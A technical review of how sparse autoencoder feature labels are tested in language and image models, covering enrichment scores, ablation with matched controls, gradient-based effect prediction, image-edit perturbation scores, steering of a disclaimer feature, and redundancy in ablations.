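For each SAE, the researchers also tested four null features that should fail: a random direction, the direction of the most enriched feature with its coordinates shuffled, the same direction with added noise, and the real feature that fired least often. All 16 failed, with fold enrichments of at most 1.2, but the researchers acknowledge that these nulls are a weak test. The noisy copy should have been the hardest to reject, yet it scored only 1.0 to 1.2, compared with 137 to 187 for the original. One possible reason is that three of the four nulls had an activation threshold of zero, so they may have fired far more often than real features do. A direction that fires at half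 of all positions can't have a fold enrichment above 2.

Between 605 and 1,453 features per SAE passed the limit of 4. The researchers took the 150 most enriched from each SAE and ablated them one at a time. They then measured the rise in the model's loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct next token a lower probability. Let $\Delta L_C$ be the average rise where the next token is the labelled one, and $\Delta L_{\neg C}$ the average rise everywhere else. The specificity score of feature $f$ is

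$$S_f = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\mathrm{SE}\left[\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}\right]}$$

where SE is the standard error, calculated from whole sequences of text instead of single tokens. Ablation supports a label if $S_f$ exceeds 1.96 and $\Delta L_C$ is positive.

Removing any active feature may disturb the model, so the researchers matched each feature with three controls from the same SAE that had similar firing rates and activation strengths but different labels. They ablated each control and scored it on the original feature's label. They dropped 191 of the 600 features because the labelled token was too rare in the test text, and four more that had no suitable control.

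| Setting | Features tested | Label supported | Matched controls supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 93 | 24% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 111 | 54% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 99 | 42% | 2% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 102 | 58% | 0% |
| All | 405 | 45% | 0.5% |

Enrichment is informative, since an enriched feature was 45 percentage points more likely to affect its labelled token than an equally active feature with another label (95% confidence interval 29 to 58). But enrichment alone does not establish that a label is correct, because more than half of the labels failed. A stricter cutoff would not have helped much, as only 55% of labels passed even among the ten most enriched features in each setting.

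The control rate is low partly because at least two of a feature's three controls had to pass. With one control per feature, the rate is 2%, about what would be expected by chance with a limit of 1.96. The 45% excludes 191 features that were too rare to test, and would fall to 31% if they counted as failures. Of these features, 118 shared the label "send", from the name "Townsend". That token occurred 140 times in the labelling text, all in one article, and never in the test text.

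The researchers set their plan before the first run with matched controls but changed several parts of it after seeing the result. The first run supported 46% of labels and 7% of controls, so the main finding doesn't depend on the changes. But the finding may not extend to larger models or to broader concepts. A label such as "sarcasm" has no single next token on which to measure the loss.

### Could the test have detected a real effect?

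A label can fail because the feature has no specific effect or because the test is too insensitive to detect one. To measure the test's sensitivity, the researchers needed directions that were sure to affect the model's predictions. For each label, they computed the gradient of the token's logit, which is the direction in activation space that raises the logit fastest. Ablating this direction should make the model worse at predicting the token.

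In Pythia-160M, the test detected 79% of the positive controls at layer 4 and all of them at layer 8. In Pythia-410M, it detected 55% at layer 16 but only 7% at layer 8, where ablation usually harmed the labelled token less than other tokens. The controls may be at fault, because ablation removes the activations' component along a direction, and removing a negative component raises the labelled token's logit. Real features passed much more often (42%) than the controls at layer 8 of Pythia-410M, so the test can detect some effects there, but the number it misses is unknown.

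In the two validated settings, ablation supported 40% of labels and no matched controls. The test detected 90% of the positive controls in those settings, so correcting for missed effects would raise the 40% only to about 44%. The true figure could be higher, because the positive controls were gradient directions chosen for their effect on the token, and real features may have weaker effects. The researchers also used the same score to select the valid settings and to measure detection in them, which favours a high detection rate.

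A second test activated each feature where it is normally inactive and checked whether the model became better at predicting the labelled token. This supported the labels of 65% of the 405 features, including 100 of the 222 that had failed the ablation test. 30% of the features failed both tests. A feature could pass the activation test because its direction promotes the token, even if the model rarely uses it in ordinary text. The activation test was not part of the original plan and had no matched controls, so its 65% is not directly comparable with the ablation test's 45%.

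A wrong label can also pass an ablation test. For example, the feature that promotes women's first names, including "April", "May" and "June", might be labelled "months". Ablating it would harm predictions of those three months, which would worsen the average result for month names, while predictions at most other positions in the text would hardly change. The label could therefore get a high specificity score. To expose the error, a researcher would have to measure the loss on the other nine months and on names such as "Alice" and "Grace".

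Labels based on the tokens that a feature promotes may do better in ablation tests than labels based on the texts that activate it. Liu and Deng read labels from the weights of the SAE and the language model. They sampled 100 features per layer whose ten most promoted tokens formed a coherent group. They paired each with a feature from the same layer that fired at the same position and had a direction of similar length, but promoted no such group. Across 16 sets of comparisons in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, removing the coherent feature had the larger effect on the logit of its top token in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the paired features.

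This result partly follows from how the features were chosen. A feature qualified because its direction raises the logits of a certain group of tokens, so subtracting that direction should lower those logits unless later layers compensate. Liu and Deng also used the prompt on which each feature fires most strongly. The result doesn't cover most of Gemma 2's features, which promote no such group.

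### Why activations do not determine the effect of an intervention

Guo and colleagues prove the claim, mentioned earlier, that statistics on activations cannot in general determine the effect of an intervention. A simple version of the proof needs only two directions. Suppose a model's activations have two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are equal in every text anyone has observed, and the output always equals their common value. All of the following functions fit these observations, whatever the number $t$:

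$$F_t(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + t\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

On the observed texts the second term is zero, so every $F_t$ gives the same output. If a researcher intervenes and adds 1 to $x_1$ alone, the output changes by $t$, which could be large, zero or negative. More text of the same kind can't reveal $t$, because the two coordinates are always equal in it. A linear probe, which is a regression of the output on $x_1$, would have a slope of 1 whatever $t$ is, so it would predict that the output rises by 1.

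The full proof takes any direction perpendicular to all the differences between observed activations and adds a term to the output that varies only along that direction. The term doesn't change the output on the observed data, but it changes the effect of an intervention that moves activations in that direction. An enrichment score depends only on activations and concept labels, so it would stay the same even though the intervention's effect changed.

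In their evaluation, Guo's group used at most 11 prompts in each statistical comparison, and the activations of 11 prompts can differ along no more than ten directions. Nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside those directions. Using more prompts would cover more directions, but it still wouldn't separate two features that always occur together.

The proof allows the rest of the model to be almost any smooth function, whereas a real model has fixed weights that researchers can inspect. The proof is also consistent with activations and effects being related in practice, as the Pythia results show they are.

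Because the weights are available, researchers can compute the gradient of the output $F$ at the activations $H$ and use it to predict the effect of an edit $\Delta(H)$:

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H) \cdot \nabla F(H)\right]$$

Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the model per prompt, the same calculation that training uses. Guo's group compared the gradient's predictions with a linear probe's on single-feature ablations that had some effect. The table shows the share of these ablations for which each method predicted the correct sign.

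| Model | Gradient | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 97% | 35% |

The probe scored worse than a coin toss partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. It read only the last position of the prompt, so it predicted zero for any feature that never fires there. A probe that read every position would presumably get more signs right. Where the probe and the gradient both predicted more than a negligible effect, they agreed on the sign for 217 of 331 pairs of feature and task. Even then, the probe's prediction was typically 7 to 11 times as large as the gradient's.

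Gradient predictions are reliable only for fairly small changes. When Guo's group pushed features by five times their maximum activation, the predictions were off by more than half for most of the features in their main selection. A gradient also provides no label, since it can identify a feature that would change the probability of "Turkish", for example, but not what that feature responds to.

### Changing one attribute of an image

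What a feature responds to can be just as uncertain, because concepts occur together. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) describes an image feature whose best-matching annotation, "sports ball", was misleading. The four images that activated it most strongly all had to do with tennis, but one contained no visible ball, so the feature probably responds to tennis.

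Klotz's group trained SAEs on CLIP and DINOv2, two models that turn images into vectors. They used bird photographs annotated with 312 attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern, and photographs of everyday scenes annotated with 80 types of object. Since an SAE may split one concept across several features, they matched each attribute to a small group of features, in four steps:

1. Choose the feature that best matches the images with the attribute.
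2. Set aside the images with the attribute on which that feature fires.
3. Choose the feature that best matches the images that remain, and repeat.
4. Stop when another feature no longer improves the group's F1, or when the group has three features.

The group counts as active if any of its features is active. Adding a feature can therefore raise recall but can't remove false firings, so the preferred version of the method gives precision more weight than recall when choosing features.

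In the earlier example of twelve features that each respond to one month, a single feature had an F1 of 0.15 for month names. Three together would reach 0.4, and all twelve would reach 1. When Klotz's group allowed up to 20 features per bird attribute, half of the attributes needed five or fewer.

A larger SAE offers more candidates, so its best match improves by luck alone. The scores of untrained SAEs rose steadily with size for both image models and both sets of photographs. Klotz's group therefore subtracted the F1 of an untrained SAE of the same size:

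$$\Delta\text{MATCHScore} = F_1^{\text{trained}} - F_1^{\text{untrained}}$$

They then tested the matches by intervening on the images. An image generator changed one attribute of a bird, for example from a solid to a spotted breast, or removed one type of object from a scene. After automatic and manual checks, 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes remained. With 1 for an active group and 0 for an inactive one, the perturbation score is

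$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in the group matched to the added attribute, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the average change in the group matched to the removed one. The highest possible score is 2 for the birds and 1 for the scenes, where nothing was added. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero.

Larger SAEs often matched the annotations better but responded worse to the edits. When trained on CLIP's vectors for the birds, SAEs that keep a fixed number of activations per image matched better up to 2,048 features, but their perturbation score peaked early and then fell sharply. On the scenes, the perturbation score eventually fell for three of the four types of SAE, although their matches had improved or held steady. For the fourth type, which has a nested dictionary, the score rose up to 2,048 features. The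 decline was milder with DINOv2. Across all the SAEs trained on CLIP, the match and the perturbation score were positively correlated on the birds but, with these groups of features, almost uncorrelated on the scenes.

The results for birds may arise because a large SAE has room for features that respond to particular species. Such a feature would match "striped breast" well if the species has one, but it might not respond when an edit changes only the breast. Klotz and colleagues did not test this explanation.

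The edits were not perfect either. In a blind recheck, reviewers rejected about 11% of the bird pairs that the automatic filter had passed. Groups matched to attributes the edit should not have affected also changed state in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. The researchers consider these rates low, but some of the response to an edit is still not specific to the edited attribute.

Such edits are much easier to make in text. If a feature fires on "April", "May" and "June", replacing "April" with "October" in a sentence would help show whether the feature responds to months or to people's names. Like the image edits, this would test what activates the feature, but not whether the model uses it.

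### Steering a feature called "AI self-disclaimer"

Steering means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used steering to test a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that is most active on answers with phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but". They gave the feature the working label "AI self-disclaimer". They steered the model as it answered eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", generating 12 answers to each question at each steering strength.

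| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

Negative steering reduced disclaimers, as expected from the label. Positive steering should have kept them common, but it also reduced them. At +500, the model often replaced the disclaimer with solemn reflections on contemplation and the nature of thought. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes an activation regime, the kind of text in which the feature is normally active, and not what the direction does at other strengths.

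Much of the change at +500 may be damage to the text. Only 12 of the 96 answers had varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word phrases, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The standard check for garbled text flagged none of the steered answers. The steering vector was also more than half as long as the model's activations typically are while it writes an answer. It may have taken the feature well beyond its range in ordinary text, in which case the label could still be right within that range.

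A similar feature in Gemma 2 gave a cleaner result. Steering at a strength of −200 reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97% to 61% and raised the share written in a collective "we" voice from 6% to 100%. Of these steered answers, 89% were intact by the same criteria. The label predicts the drop in disclaimers but doesn't cover the "we" voice, so it is more incomplete than wrong. The evidence is 36 answers to three prompts.

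Nobody knows how common such cases are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 features in Qwen and found no further convincing case, but they point out that steering strong enough to change Qwen's style also made its text repetitive.

### What a failed intervention leaves open

A failed ablation is evidence against the claim that the model needs the feature for the measured output. It does not refute an association, which concerns only when the feature is active. The feature may also matter for a different output. The Pythia experiment measured only next-token prediction, and the Geneformer ablations only changes in gene logits. If a feature detects an opening quotation mark, its main effect might come fifty tokens later, where the quotation ends.

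Averages can also hide an effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the effect of steering varied between inputs and was sometimes the opposite of what was intended. If removing a feature helps the model in some contexts and harms it in others, the average change in loss could be close to zero.

An ablation can also fail because another part of the model compensates for the missing feature. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes this as self-repair, in which later parts of the model adjust after an ablation and the behaviour partly survives. Suppose the output is the larger of two feature activations, $\max(a, b)$, and both are 1. Removing either feature alone changes nothing, so ablating them one at a time would suggest that neither matters, but removing both lowers the output by 1.

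Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found something like this in Qwen. When they suppressed any one of three features at a strength of −500, the model still gave intact recipes and instructions for changing a tyre. When they suppressed all three together, 7 of 72 answers contained the placeholder text described earlier. To check whether the effect was specific to these features, they suppressed five other sets of three features, all active on ordinary tasks, and found no placeholders in 360 answers.

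However, the joint intervention was also larger, because the three directions combined were almost twice as long as one. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered a single feature about as strongly, placeholders appeared in 1 of 90 answers, and the confidence interval for that rate overlaps slightly with the one for the joint intervention. In Llama 3.1, suppressing one feature with matched strength garbled 12.5% of answers to ordinary tasks, compared with 20.8% for three features, but with only 24 answers each, this is not a clear difference. A test for redundancy therefore needs to compare the joint intervention with a single-feature intervention of equal strength.

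Features can also overlap without masking each other's effects. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that removed 20 pairs of features from the same biological pathway. Removing both features had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, with a median ratio of 0.74. The study calls this redundancy, but if the features were hidden backups for each other, removing both would have more effect than the sum. A ratio below 1 fits a case like $\min(a, b)$, where the output needs both features, so removing either one lowers it and single ablations would detect both.

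Redundancy therefore needs to be tested, because otherwise it could excuse any failed ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes a chosen set of components, looks for others whose own ablation now has a larger effect than before, and tests whether those compensate for the loss. The same method could be applied to the Pythia features. The 118 features labelled "send" suggest that these SAEs contain many near-duplicates, but the researchers ablated features one at a time. Removing all the features with the same label together, and comparing the effect with that of removing equally large sets of matched controls, would show how many of the failed labels had a backup.
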